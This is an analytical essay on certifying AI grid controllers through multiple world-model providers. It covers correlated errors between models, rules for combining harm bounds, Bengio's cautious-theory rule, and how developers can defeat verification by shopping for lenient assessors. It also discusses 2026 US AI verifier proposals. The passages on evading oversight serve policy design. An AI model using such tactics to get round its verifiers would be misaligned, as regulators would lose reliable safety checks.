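A second provider costs money that could have gone into improving the first. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several separately developed versions are more reliable than one good version and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. He accepted that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but argued that using three ordinary programs that vote together still improves reliability over one ordinary program by more than the best available development methods do.

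Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, replied to Hatton that the gain from voting may change as programs get better. To imitate better development, they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs step by step. Groups of three failed 19 times less often than single programs with all 27 included, 7 times less often without the worst four, and 92 times less often without the worst 15. In data from the NASA experiment, the gain was generally smaller where the programs were more reliable. Hatton's result may hold in many cases, but it is not a general rule.

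Lui Sha, a computer scientist, asked in 2001 whether a fixed budget is better spent on one program or on three that vote. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (leepike, 2009), he concluded that one program is almost always better. His disagreement with Hatton is largely about how much extra effort improves reliability. A grid model contains two opposite effects.

The first favours a single provider. Much of the cost of a world model is fixed, because each provider must clean the data, build the software, hire power engineers and go through validation before it can improve anything. Suppose this costs €3 million and the authority has €10 million. One provider would have €7 million left to improve its model, while two providers with €5 million each would have €2 million left each, less than a third as much.

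The second effect favours two providers. Errors in a model get steadily harder to find, because the common ones show up first. In one large set of IBM records that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Money spent looking for such faults in one model might achieve more if it were spent on a second model that lacks them.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. The cheapest way to get a second model is to have the same AI system write it from the same data, but that model is also the most likely to repeat the first one's errors. Testing relays and collecting separate records are still expensive.

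A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose one provider with the whole budget builds a model that fails on 1 percent of unsafe controllers. Two providers with half the effort each build models that fail on 2 percent, and the authority issues a certificate only if the controller passes under both. If each model has failure rate q and their errors have correlation r, both fail with probability

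q² + r × q × (1 − q)

With q = 0.02, this is 0.0004 + 0.0196r. The pair is safer than the single model if the result is below 0.01, which requires r to be below about 0.49. At Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, the pair would miss 0.8 percent of unsafe controllers instead of 1 percent, a modest gain for the extra work of running two providers.

The limit on r depends heavily on how much quality each provider loses.

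| Failure rate of each half-budget model | The pair is safer if the correlation is below |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.66 |
| 2% | 0.49 |
| 3% | 0.31 |
| 3.5% | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0 |

The 3.5 percent row corresponds to the €10 million example if the failure rate is inversely proportional to useful effort. At a correlation of 0.39, the pair in that row would be less safe than the single model, so fixed costs alone can make two providers less safe than one.

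The calculation also counts only false certificates. Requiring two passes gives a safe controller two chances to be wrongly rejected. If the single model rejects 1 percent of safe controllers and each cheaper model rejects 2 percent, the pair rejects between 2 and 4 percent, depending on how often both reject the same controller. Other ways of combining the two results would change both error rates.

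The cases are not a random sample either, because a developer who knows both models can search for a controller that passes under both. The joint failure rate may therefore be higher among submitted controllers than among typical unsafe ones. The search should be harder with two models than with one, but the formula doesn't show by how much.

If the authority has extra money and can add a second provider without weakening the first, doing so cannot increase the number of false certificates, because every controller still has to pass under the original model. The authority then has to compare the second provider with other uses of the money, such as testing relays.

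### A procedure for the authority

An authority can start by auditing where each model came from. Under the admission checklist, providers have already declared the data, code and assumptions that their models share. The authority adds to this list the equipment tests and textbooks behind each model, the people who built it and their previous employers, and any AI system that helped to write it. It can then draw a family tree like those of the climate scientists, with a separate branch for each part of the model. If two providers have independent weather models but take their relay failure rates from the same report, they count as one source on relays.

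The audit requires few resources and can rule out a second provider early, but it cannot show that two models make separate errors. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared no code and still made some of the same mistakes.

Next, both models assess the same test cases, which neither provider has seen. The authority can write controllers with planted defects, such as one that overloads a line whenever two others fail, and establish from physics or equipment tests that these controllers are unsafe. It should also include safe controllers, to measure false refusals, and some planted defects that depend on several relays failing together. Staff run frozen copies of both models on every case and record each mistake.

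The hidden cases must stay separate from those that providers use to correct their models. If both providers fixed every error that the hidden cases revealed, rerunning those cases would show no shared errors, even if the models still shared errors elsewhere. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, by Popov and Littlewood, examines a related trade-off: debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of acceptance tests so that the tests would not filter out common faults before the experiment.

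The authority can use the results to estimate the joint failure rate, which is the share of unsafe controllers that both models wrongly pass. Suppose it runs 2,000 unsafe controllers and each model wrongly passes 40. If the errors were unrelated, the expected number that both pass would be 40 × 40 / 2,000, or 0.8. If both models actually pass the same 8 controllers, that is ten times the expected number and about 8 standard deviations above it. Nogueira and colleagues compare observed and expected counts in this way for pairs of programs. In this example, the joint failure rate is 8/2,000, or 0.4 percent, and the error correlation is about 0.18.

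Eight joint failures are few, so the authority should also calculate an upper limit on the joint failure rate. Chen calculates an exact confidence interval for the share of questions that every language model gets wrong, and the same method works here. With 95 percent confidence, the joint failure rate is below about 0.72 percent. If a single model with the whole budget would miss 1 percent of the same cases, the pair is probably safer. If the two models had shared no failures, the upper limit would still be 0.15 percent, nearly four times the 0.04 percent expected if the models failed independently. The authority would need about 7,500 cases without a joint failure to show a rate as low as 0.04 percent.

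These limits assume that the cases are separate and typical of unsafe controllers. Testing 2,000 small variations on five defects provides much less information than testing 2,000 different defects. The authority should therefore report results for each kind of defect and weight each result by how often it expects that kind to occur. Otherwise, a low overall rate could hide that both models always fail on shared relay software.

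Planted defects also cover only hazards the authority has thought of. If a provider's model relies on an AI system that answers questions, Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that the tester can run without knowing the right answer. The tester gives each system two opposite statements, for example that a single software update can disable relays at several substations and that it cannot. A system that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if both providers' systems accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses systems that consistently give the same wrong answer, so passing it is weak evidence of independence.

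If the upper limit for the pair is no better than the estimate for the single model, a third provider that uses the same data and methods is unlikely to help. The authority would do better to pay for what both models lack. For instance, it could send a deliberately faulty update to real relays in a laboratory and require both providers to account for the result.

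## Turning several harm bounds into one decision

Suppose three accepted providers assess the same grid controller and put its yearly probability of a major blackout at no more than 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.003. The limit is 0.001, so whether the controller enters service depends on how the authority combines the three figures. The authority should choose the rule before it sees the figures, because afterwards the developer will argue for whichever rule lets the controller pass.

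### The rules and their two kinds of error

The authority could require the controller to pass under every model, under a majority of them, or under at least one. It could also compare the highest bound, or a weighted average of the bounds, with the limit. Requiring a pass under every model is equivalent to comparing the highest bound with the limit. Requiring at least one pass depends only on the lowest bound, and a majority vote among an odd number of providers depends only on the middle one.

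Suppose each of three providers wrongly passes 5 percent of unsafe controllers and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must pass a controller, an unsafe one gets a certificate only when all three err, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. A safe one gets a certificate only when none of them errs, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9 percent, so the authority refuses 27.1 percent of safe controllers. Under majority voting, an unsafe controller gets a certificate when at least two providers err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725 percent.

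| Rule | Figure compared with the limit | False certificates | False refusals | The grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Highest bound, 0.003 | 0.0125% | 27.1% | Refused |
| Majority | Middle bound, 0.0007 | 0.725% | 2.8% | Certified |
| Any one suffices | Lowest bound, 0.0004 | 14.3% | 0.1% | Certified |
| Equal-weight average | 0.00137 | Depends on the size of the bounds | Depends on the size of the bounds | Refused |

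The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described this trade-off in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). An organisation accepts more bad projects if any one manager can approve them, and rejects more good ones if every level must approve. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the comparison to committees.

The better rule depends on how much damage each error does. Compared with a majority vote, requiring all three to pass prevents about 0.7 false certificates per 100 unsafe controllers and adds 24.3 false refusals per 100 safe ones. If developers submit equal numbers of safe and unsafe controllers, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if a false certificate does more than 34 times as much damage as a false refusal. If nine in ten controllers are safe, that threshold rises to about 307 times. A falsely certified controller with a true risk of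 0.003 would cause a regional blackout only about once every 333 years, though each blackout would be extremely expensive.

A weakness of the middle bound is that it would still be 0.0007 if the strictest provider's bound were 0.3 instead of 0.003. A weighted average does respond to the size of that bound. It is an upper limit on the overall risk if one of the three models is right and the weights are the probabilities that each is the right one. But the result is sensitive to the weights. If the two lenient providers share the remaining weight equally, the controller passes when the strict provider's weight is below about 18 percent. A geometric average, the cube root of the product of the three bounds, gives 0.00094 and also lets the controller pass.

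Thirty years of grid records are not enough to determine which provider is right or what the weights should be. If the authority starts with equal weights and treats each bound as an estimate of the blackout rate, it would take about 320 years without a blackout to bring the average below the limit.

### Open choice as a decision rule

If a developer can try every accepted provider and report only the favourable result, open choice amounts to a rule that certifies 14.3 percent of unsafe controllers. Few authorities would openly adopt such a rule. Under open choice, the authority sees the bound of 0.0004 but never learns of the bound of 0.003.

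Admitting more providers makes this worse. With ten independent providers of the same quality, an unsafe controller would pass under at least one of them 40 percent of the time. If the developer had to name its provider before running any model, the rate would stay at 5 percent, unless the developer already knew which provider was lenient. There is evidence from other industries on how often firms shop for lenient assessors. The authority can remove the simplest form of the problem by requiring providers to report every run to it directly, including runs the developer abandons.

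### What shared errors do to each rule

The figures for independent providers are too optimistic because separately built models tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose 2 percent of unsafe controllers are dangerous because of a hazard that all three models omit. Each model still wrongly passes 5 percent of unsafe controllers overall, and the models' other errors are independent.

| Rule | False certificates if errors are independent | With a shared blind spot on 2% of unsafe controllers | Worst possible case |
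|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 5% |
| Majority | 0.725% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Any one suffices | 14.3% | 10.7% | 15% |

Requiring all three to pass now reduces false certificates from 5 percent to 2 percent, a factor of 2.5 instead of 400. If the providers' wrongful refusals remain independent, the authority still refuses 27.1 percent of safe controllers. The stricter rule also prevents fewer additional false certificates than before when compared with a majority vote. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe controllers, a false certificate would have to be 91 times as damaging as a false refusal to justify the stricter rule, up from 34.

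The last column follows from *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024), which covers estimates that depend on each other in any way. If each of three bounds is too low at most 5 percent of the time, the highest is also too low at most 5 percent of the time, the middle one at most 7.5 percent and the lowest at most 15 percent. The middle bound reaches 7.5 percent if errors always come in pairs. For example, if each of the three possible pairs of providers errs together on 2.5 percent of unsafe controllers, each provider errs on 5 percent because it belongs to two pairs, but a majority errs on 7.5 percent. Relying on a majority of three can therefore be less safe than relying on a single provider, which is not possible if all three must pass a controller.

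A unanimous verdict from AI systems is weaker evidence than it seems because the systems share errors. When all nine language models on Kohli's panel gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. More sophisticated voting methods recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

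### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives a cautious rule that takes the highest estimate of harm among the theories that remain plausible. This rule is an argument for listening to the most worried assessor. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that member's, whereas a vote can overrule that member.

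The rule gives an upper bound on the probability of harm that the true theory assigns to a given action in a given situation. It applies to each action separately, so if a grid operator makes a decision every five minutes, the rule would have to block any decision with a risk above roughly one in 100 million to keep the total yearly risk below 0.001.

The proof uses the number 1 divided by the true theory's probability. On average, this number does not rise from one observation to the next. A positive number with this property has a probability of at most d of ever reaching 1/d times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare this number to a share price. If holding the share never makes a profit on average, the chance that its price ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most 5 percent.

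With probability at least 1 − d, the true theory's probability never falls below d times its starting value. Suppose a theory in which relay software fails everywhere at once starts at 0.1, and d is 0.05. If the theory is true, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the records will ever lower its probability below 0.005. If the cut-off for the plausible set is below 0.005, the theory therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of always staying in the set. While it is in the set, the set's highest estimate is at least as high as the theory's own. The guarantee covers all times and situations together, so the 5 percent does not build up with each decision. It also holds when the controller's changes to the grid affect the data.

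A simpler version needs no cut-off, but its bound is much looser. It multiplies each theory's probability by its estimate of harm, then divides the largest product by d times the true theory's starting probability. In the earlier example of three theories about blackouts, the largest product is 0.05 × 0.004, or 0.0002. Dividing it by 0.005 gives a bound of 0.04, ten times the cautious rule's 0.004. If the true theory started out improbable, the bound can exceed 1, which makes it useless.

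The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the system calculates the probabilities exactly. A badly chosen cut-off can also hide the errors that matter most. In the experiment with the exploding gambling machine, a high cut-off usually made the rule underestimate the danger of actions that had an even chance of causing an explosion. The rule still looked cautious overall because it often overestimated the harm from safer actions. An authority that tested a decision rule only on typical controllers could be misled in the same way.

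Taking the highest of several providers' bounds follows the committee's logic, but it is safe only if at least one of them is high enough, and nobody can assume that with three providers.

### Many theories inside one provider

A provider using Bengio's approach could weigh thousands of theories about how blackouts start. This has advantages over three companies with one model each. The provider would test every theory on the same data, so differences in records or definitions would not distort the comparison. A theory with a probability of 2 percent would still affect the result, whereas no company could stay in business selling a model based on it. The authority would also pay only once for data, software and validation.

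One such provider could meet Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI. But they calculate the benefit of redundancy by assuming that failures are independent, so that two safeguards that each fail once in n cases fail together once in n². Theories inside one provider share three things that prevent their failures from being independent.

One is the prior, the probabilities the provider assigns before it sees any data. If the prior gives zero probability to a fault that disables many relays at once, no amount of evidence can raise it. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, and the data are independent samples from an unchanging source, the probability moves to the candidates closest to the truth, meaning those that best predict the data. A theory that omits the relay fault but predicts every ordinary day well would do very well by this measure, and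 the provider would become increasingly confident in it.

The theories also share data. Suppose one theory describes when blackouts occur and another describes when operators record them. As long as the recording works, they fit the records equally well, and only the prior can favour one over the other. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 safety case that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection to steer the system's conclusions.

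Finally, the theories share approximations. No computer can examine every theory, so a neural network proposes which ones to consider. If it never proposes the relay-fault theory, the cautious rule cannot select it. Finding the most cautious plausible theory is also harder than estimating probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list both this search and correcting approximation errors as open problems.

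A provider that weighs many theories can therefore replace several providers that use similar data and assumptions, and would probably do the job better, but it cannot replace a provider whose prior, records and methods come from different sources. The authority can combine the two by giving the outside provider's model to the first provider as another theory to weigh. If the first provider assigns that model almost no probability, the provider should have to identify the data or assumption responsible.

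### Measuring disagreement between models

*Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) proposes measuring disagreement by dividing the highest risk estimate by the lowest. If several equally good models estimate the same risk, this ratio should be close to 1. For the three grid bounds it is 0.003/0.0004, or 7.5.

They calculated the ratio for six methods that banks commonly use to estimate value at risk at the one-day-in-a-hundred level. For the S&P 500 share index, the ratio averaged 1.76 between 1974 and 2012. It stayed near 2 in most recessions but reached 9.52 in the crash of 1987 and 6.74 in the crisis of 2008. For the insurer AIG, it reached 13.89 in 2008. *Marginals Versus Copulas* (2021) uses a different set of models and reports that their estimates differed most in October 2008.

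No single method consistently gave the highest or lowest figure, and Danielsson and colleagues conclude that the ratios do not depend on any particular model. Their 2008 results support this less clearly, because leaving out one method would have lowered the peak ratio from 6.74 to 4.44. Even so, the models disagreed far more than usual.

Their explanation for the calm periods is that banks adopted these methods because they worked in normal times, and would have dropped any method that sharply disagreed with the rest. The methods treat sudden shocks very differently, but the difference becomes visible only when a shock arrives. An authority that admits grid models mainly for predicting everyday line trips would select for agreement in the same way. It should therefore also calculate the ratio for heatwaves, storms and multiple failures.

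The numbers from finance do not apply to harm bounds, because value at risk is the size of a loss and a harm bound is a probability. Suppose two models both use a bell curve, but one assumes fluctuations 1.76 times as large. For a loss of four standard deviations in the model with smaller fluctuations, that model gives a probability of about 1 in 32,000 and the other gives about 1 in 87. A modest disagreement about size therefore produces probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 300. Similarly, a ratio of 7.5 between bounds on a rare blackout may reflect a fairly small difference in assumptions. A ratio close to 1 does not show that the models are right, since they may all omit the same hazard.

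Danielsson and colleagues reject averaging the models because some users want stable estimates and others want estimates that react quickly. That objection is weaker for an authority that enforces a single limit. The stronger objection here is that an average hides why the models disagree.

### When to investigate instead of voting

European bank supervisors have a procedure for finding that reason. Under Article 78, *Supervisory benchmarking of internal approaches for calculating own funds requirements*, banks run their own models on the same test portfolios at least once a year. If a bank's results differ greatly from its peers', or results vary widely across banks, supervisors must find out why. They must order a correction if a model clearly underestimates the capital a bank needs and differences in actual risk do not explain the gap. The correction must not push banks towards a preferred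 method or herd behaviour. Supervisors must also look at cases where the models are unusually similar.

The latest exercise, reported in EBA (2026), covered 43 banks. Value at risk varied less than in most earlier years, but estimates for stressed conditions still varied more than value at risk did. Supervisors considered most of the deviations justified, so a model that differs from the others is often right.

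For a grid controller, the authority should investigate when some bounds are above the limit and others are below it. It should also investigate when all three pass but differ by more than a preset ratio, since at least one model must then be badly wrong or very loose. Staff can find the cause by running the models on the same scenarios and swapping assumptions between them one at a time.

Suppose they find that 0.0025 of the strict provider's 0.003 bound comes from a relay software fault that the other two models omit. If laboratory tests confirm the fault and its estimated frequency, the other bounds rise to 0.0029 and 0.0032, and the controller fails under all three models, although a majority vote on the original bounds would have certified it. If the tests show that the relays reliably reject faulty updates, the strict bound falls to 0.0005 and the controller passes under all three.

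There is still a good argument for majority voting. With the error rates used above, independent errors, and equal numbers of safe and unsafe controllers, a controller that passes under two models and fails under one is safe about 97 percent of the time, so most lone objections are false alarms. But suppose two providers share a blind spot on 4 percent of unsafe controllers while the third is independent. A lone objection is then right about 14 percent of the time, and a majority vote certifies 4.1 percent of unsafe controllers, almost as many as a single provider would. Objections therefore deserve the most attention when they come from a provider whose sources differ from the others'.

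A workable compromise is to refuse a controller that fails under two or three models and investigate one that fails under exactly one. If errors are independent and investigators reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, the authority would falsely certify 0.08 percent of unsafe controllers and refuse 5.2 percent of safe ones. With the 4 percent blind spot, the false certification rate would rise to only 0.6 percent. The drawback is that about a quarter of safe controllers would need an investigation.

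### If the strictest model decides

Critics can object that the highest-bound rule makes every decision depend on the strictest model alone. Adding a provider can raise the highest bound but never lower it. With five independent providers that each wrongly fail 10 percent of safe controllers, the authority would refuse 41 percent of safe controllers, and with ten it would refuse 65 percent. The rule also picks the highest of several bounds that may already include safety margins. Refusing a controller carries risk too, since the existing way of running the grid may cause more blackouts than the new controller would.

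This objection is convincing against a permanent veto, but less so if a strict bound only delays the certificate while the authority investigates. The admission checklist already requires the strict provider to set out the chain of failures behind its figure and to report the bound without safety margins, so the investigation can start there. If the provider can't explain its result within a fixed time, the authority can set it aside and publish its reasons. It should not set the result aside merely because the other providers disagree.

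Research on cautious AI agents suggests another way to limit the downsides of caution. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that plans for the worst case across a set of world models and may hand a decision to a trusted mentor. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty suggests that pursuing its goal has become risky. Both results are theoretical, and the 2026 paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

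An authority could apply the same idea to a certificate. If the three models disagree only about severe storms, the authority could certify the controller for all other conditions and require human dispatchers to take over when a severe storm approaches. The dispatchers would need regular practice, because they would run the grid only on its most difficult days.

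## Choosing and paying the provider

A developer that picks its own provider can defeat even a careful decision rule, because the authority sees only the harm bound that the developer chose to buy. The developer also pays the provider's fee, which gives providers a reason to be lenient. If many controllers fail under one provider's model but pass under a rival's, the first provider will lose customers. The same conflict of interest arises wherever a company hires the firm that judges it, and economists have measured its effects in vehicle inspections, credit ratings and pollution audits.

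### Garages and rating agencies

New York State uses private garages to test vehicle emissions and caps their fees, so they have little room to compete on price. In 2013, Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more rivals nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, and new garages used leniency to attract business. Thomas Hubbard had earlier found that California drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

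A garage can learn that strict emissions tests lose it customers, even if no driver offers a bribe. The harm from exhaust is spread across everyone who breathes it, so neither the driver nor the garage gains much from an accurate test. A grid developer and its provider would be in a similar position, since households would bear most of the harm from a blackout.

The evidence from credit ratings is more disputed. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business, but in the decade to 2007 a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of American corporate ratings from roughly a tenth to roughly a third. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn could compare industries in a 2011 study. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings.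 Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. The average rating was between a tenth and half of a step higher in an industry at the 75th percentile of Fitch's share than in one at the 25th. One step is the difference between BBB and BBB+.

That change is small, and competition may not have caused it. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels and found that it disappeared once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. The vehicle tests are better evidence because they show both leniency and customers leaving after a failed test.

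### Shopping among honest providers

Developers can get lenient results even if every provider is honest. In 2009, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this for credit ratings with a mathematical model in which each agency's rating is right on average. The issuer of a security sees several ratings and publishes only the most favourable one. The issuer gains little by shopping around if the security is simple, because the agencies nearly agree, but their honest errors differ widely if it is complex. The published rating is then usually too high, and adding more agencies makes the problem worse.

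The same reasoning applies to harm bounds. Suppose a controller would cause 0.002 major blackouts a year, twice the limit. Each provider estimates this risk without bias on a logarithmic scale, and the providers' errors are independent. A typical error of a factor of 2 means about two-thirds of estimates lie between half and twice the true figure. The table gives the chance that the developer can find at least one estimate below 0.001.

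| Typical error | One provider | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.1 | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| A factor of 1.5 | 4% | 13% | 20% |
| A factor of 2 | 16% | 40% | 58% |
| A factor of 3 | 26% | 60% | 78% |

Grid models probably belong near the bottom of this table. The three bounds in the earlier example (0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.003) are about as far apart as one would expect if the typical error were a factor of three.

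If the providers shared most of their errors, the developer would gain much less from shopping among them. The authority wants providers with different methods because they catch each other's mistakes on a panel, but if the developer can choose its provider, those differences give it more chances to find a lenient result.

Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors take the published rating at face value. A certifying authority would be less naive and could set a stricter limit for any developer who had been free to shop among providers. In 2017, Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt modeled investors who know that issuers may hide ratings. These investors correct for the bias on average, but they cannot tell which issuers are hiding ratings, so the published ratings remain less informative. The authority would have the same difficulty. If it tightened the limit for everyone, it would refuse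 some safe controllers whose developers had tried only one provider.

Skreta and Veldkamp also consider letting investors commission the ratings. This reduces the bias, but the market for ratings could collapse, because each investor would rather use a rating that someone else has bought. An authority can avoid that problem by charging every developer a compulsory fee.

### The auditors of Gujarat

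A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the most direct evidence on how to fix such a system. Industrial plants there had to submit pollution audits by outside firms that they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and published the results in 2013. The trial included 473 plants, and about half stayed under the old rules.

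For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent technicians repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules during the trial and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference is unlikely to have come from recruiting better auditors.

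The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the others, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

The trial tested the changes mostly as a package, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. An authority that copied only the random assignment should not expect the same result. The re-checks would also be harder to copy, because nobody can measure the yearly risk of a regional blackout directly, as a technician can when returning to a chimney to measure the smoke again. New rules could stop a provider from skewing its results to please a developer, but they could not correct an honest mistake about relay software.

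### The benefits of competition

Rival providers may still be worth having. Fathom, an American nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the technology changes, whereas a law that prescribes one method will soon be out of date. It wants the government to set the standard and revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unreliable.

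Competition has made at least one ratings market stricter. For a long time, A.M. Best was the only agency that rated most American insurers. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found in 2012 that when Standard & Poor's entered this market, it demanded higher standards for a comparable grade. The insurers that bought its rating tended to be stronger than others with the same A.M. Best grade. They benefited from the stricter rating because customers could see who had earned it. A grid certificate that shows only a pass gives a safe developer no way to show that it met a stricter standard. If the authority published each harm bound with the provider's name, grid operators choosing between certified controllers could consider how strict each provider was.

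Who pays also affects how hard rivals try to be accurate. Investors, who lose money when a bond defaults, pay for ratings from Egan-Jones, a small agency. In 2014, Han Xia found that after Egan-Jones began to rate a company, Standard & Poor's ratings of that company became more informative. Insurers have a similar interest in accuracy, and many use several catastrophe models.

A single provider has no rival to expose its mistakes, and a developer who wants lenient assumptions has only one organisation to influence. The provider may also become too important to reject, a risk acknowledged in the European Banking Authority's rules for the shared margin model. But some markets are too small for healthy competition. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that only about five companies are building the most advanced AI models, and that government assessment could be faster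 and more independent than a new private market. If several verifiers shared five customers, a verifier could lose a third or half of its revenue by offending one of them.

If an authority assigns and pays for the work, it can keep several providers and have them compete to be more accurate on hidden test cases rather than for the developer's approval.

### American proposals for AI verifiers

In 2026, lawmakers, companies and campaigners in the United States debated similar arrangements for verifiers, which examine an AI company's models or safety procedures. None of the proposals creates a market for world models, but their rules on choosing and paying verifiers are relevant because a verifier that depends on the company it examines faces the same conflict of interest as a provider.

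Honest verifiers are also likely to disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says reliable AI evaluations are notoriously difficult to construct and finds little agreement about the main risks. By Skreta and Veldkamp's reasoning, these conditions give developers an incentive to shop for a favorable verifier.

**Licensed verifiers.** The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9925, is the most detailed plan. It would require each of the largest AI developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this applies to companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Verifiers would propose their own methods when they apply for a licence. All would judge by the same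 standard, whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but honest verifiers could easily weigh those benefits differently.

The bill tries to keep verifiers from being lenient in several ways. A verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it. The government can order another assessment to check whether a result can be reproduced. It must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to correct it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the industry.

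The developer still chooses the verifier. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result, but only for a separate yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework. For licensed verifiers, it leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Even with a fixed fee, a developer could hire a more agreeable verifier the next year. The bill's section on verification does not require developers to disclose which verifiers they approached and rejected.

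Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protects a careful verifier from ruin after an accident it could not have foreseen. But the main penalty for carelessness would then be losing the licence, and for very rare harms that may happen decades too late.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July as the latest action. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

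AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI also published, criticizes plans in Connecticut, Virginia and California mainly because developers would typically select and pay the verifier under all of them. The essay describes a multiyear pilot under a Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. Virginia has only directed a state commission to study the idea. In California, a bill that offered certified developers protection from lawsuits failed in the 2026 session.

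**A single industry body.** In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would include independent directors and company representatives. One of Google's examples is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the power grid. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for a standards body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

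A single body would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient standard, but under Google's proposal they would still hire their own auditors. The first audits would check only whether a company follows its published safety framework, and *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) calls them voluntary. Companies could respond to findings and propose corrections before the auditor completes the report, which would give them a chance to fix problems quickly. The report would then go confidentially to FARO, a proposed body that does not yet exist. FARO may never learn how serious the original problem was unless the auditor also files its first draft.

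Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessors without defining who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these details.

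In early December, the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). No date has been set for completing an audit.

AI Frontiers' essay proposes replacing this market with mandatory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also pays for mistakes. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has a much stronger reason to be accurate than a verifier does.

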